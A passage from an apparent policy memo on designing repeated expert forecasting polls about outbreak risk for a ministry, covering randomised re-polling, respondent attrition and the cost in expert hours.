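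The random split matters because earlier evidence for polling again is hard to interpret. When Parry and colleagues surveyed people again after the laboratory trial, their forecasts of a major outbreak spanned a much narrower range. But everyone had seen both the trial's result and one another's forecasts, so some may just have moved toward the group. The ministry could also show a third group the drill's results without the arguments, to find out whether the panel's discussion had persuaded anybody.

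Some experts won't answer a second time. Parry and colleagues kept 65 of their 77 respondents over three months, but Davies and Ferris (2022), in *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, had 17 public-health trainees in their first Covid forecasting tournament and only nine in their second. If more sceptics than others drop out, the median rises even if nobody has changed their mind. The ministry should therefore measure changes in opinion only among people who answered both times.

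The two polls and the panel would take roughly 380 hours of expert time, which would cost $38,000 at $100 an hour, if the first poll takes each person 45 minutes and 130 people spend half an hour each on the second. That is about a third of the time the adversarial collaboration took. Some evidence supports each step, but no trial seems to compare the whole sequence with a longer poll that takes the same number of hours.
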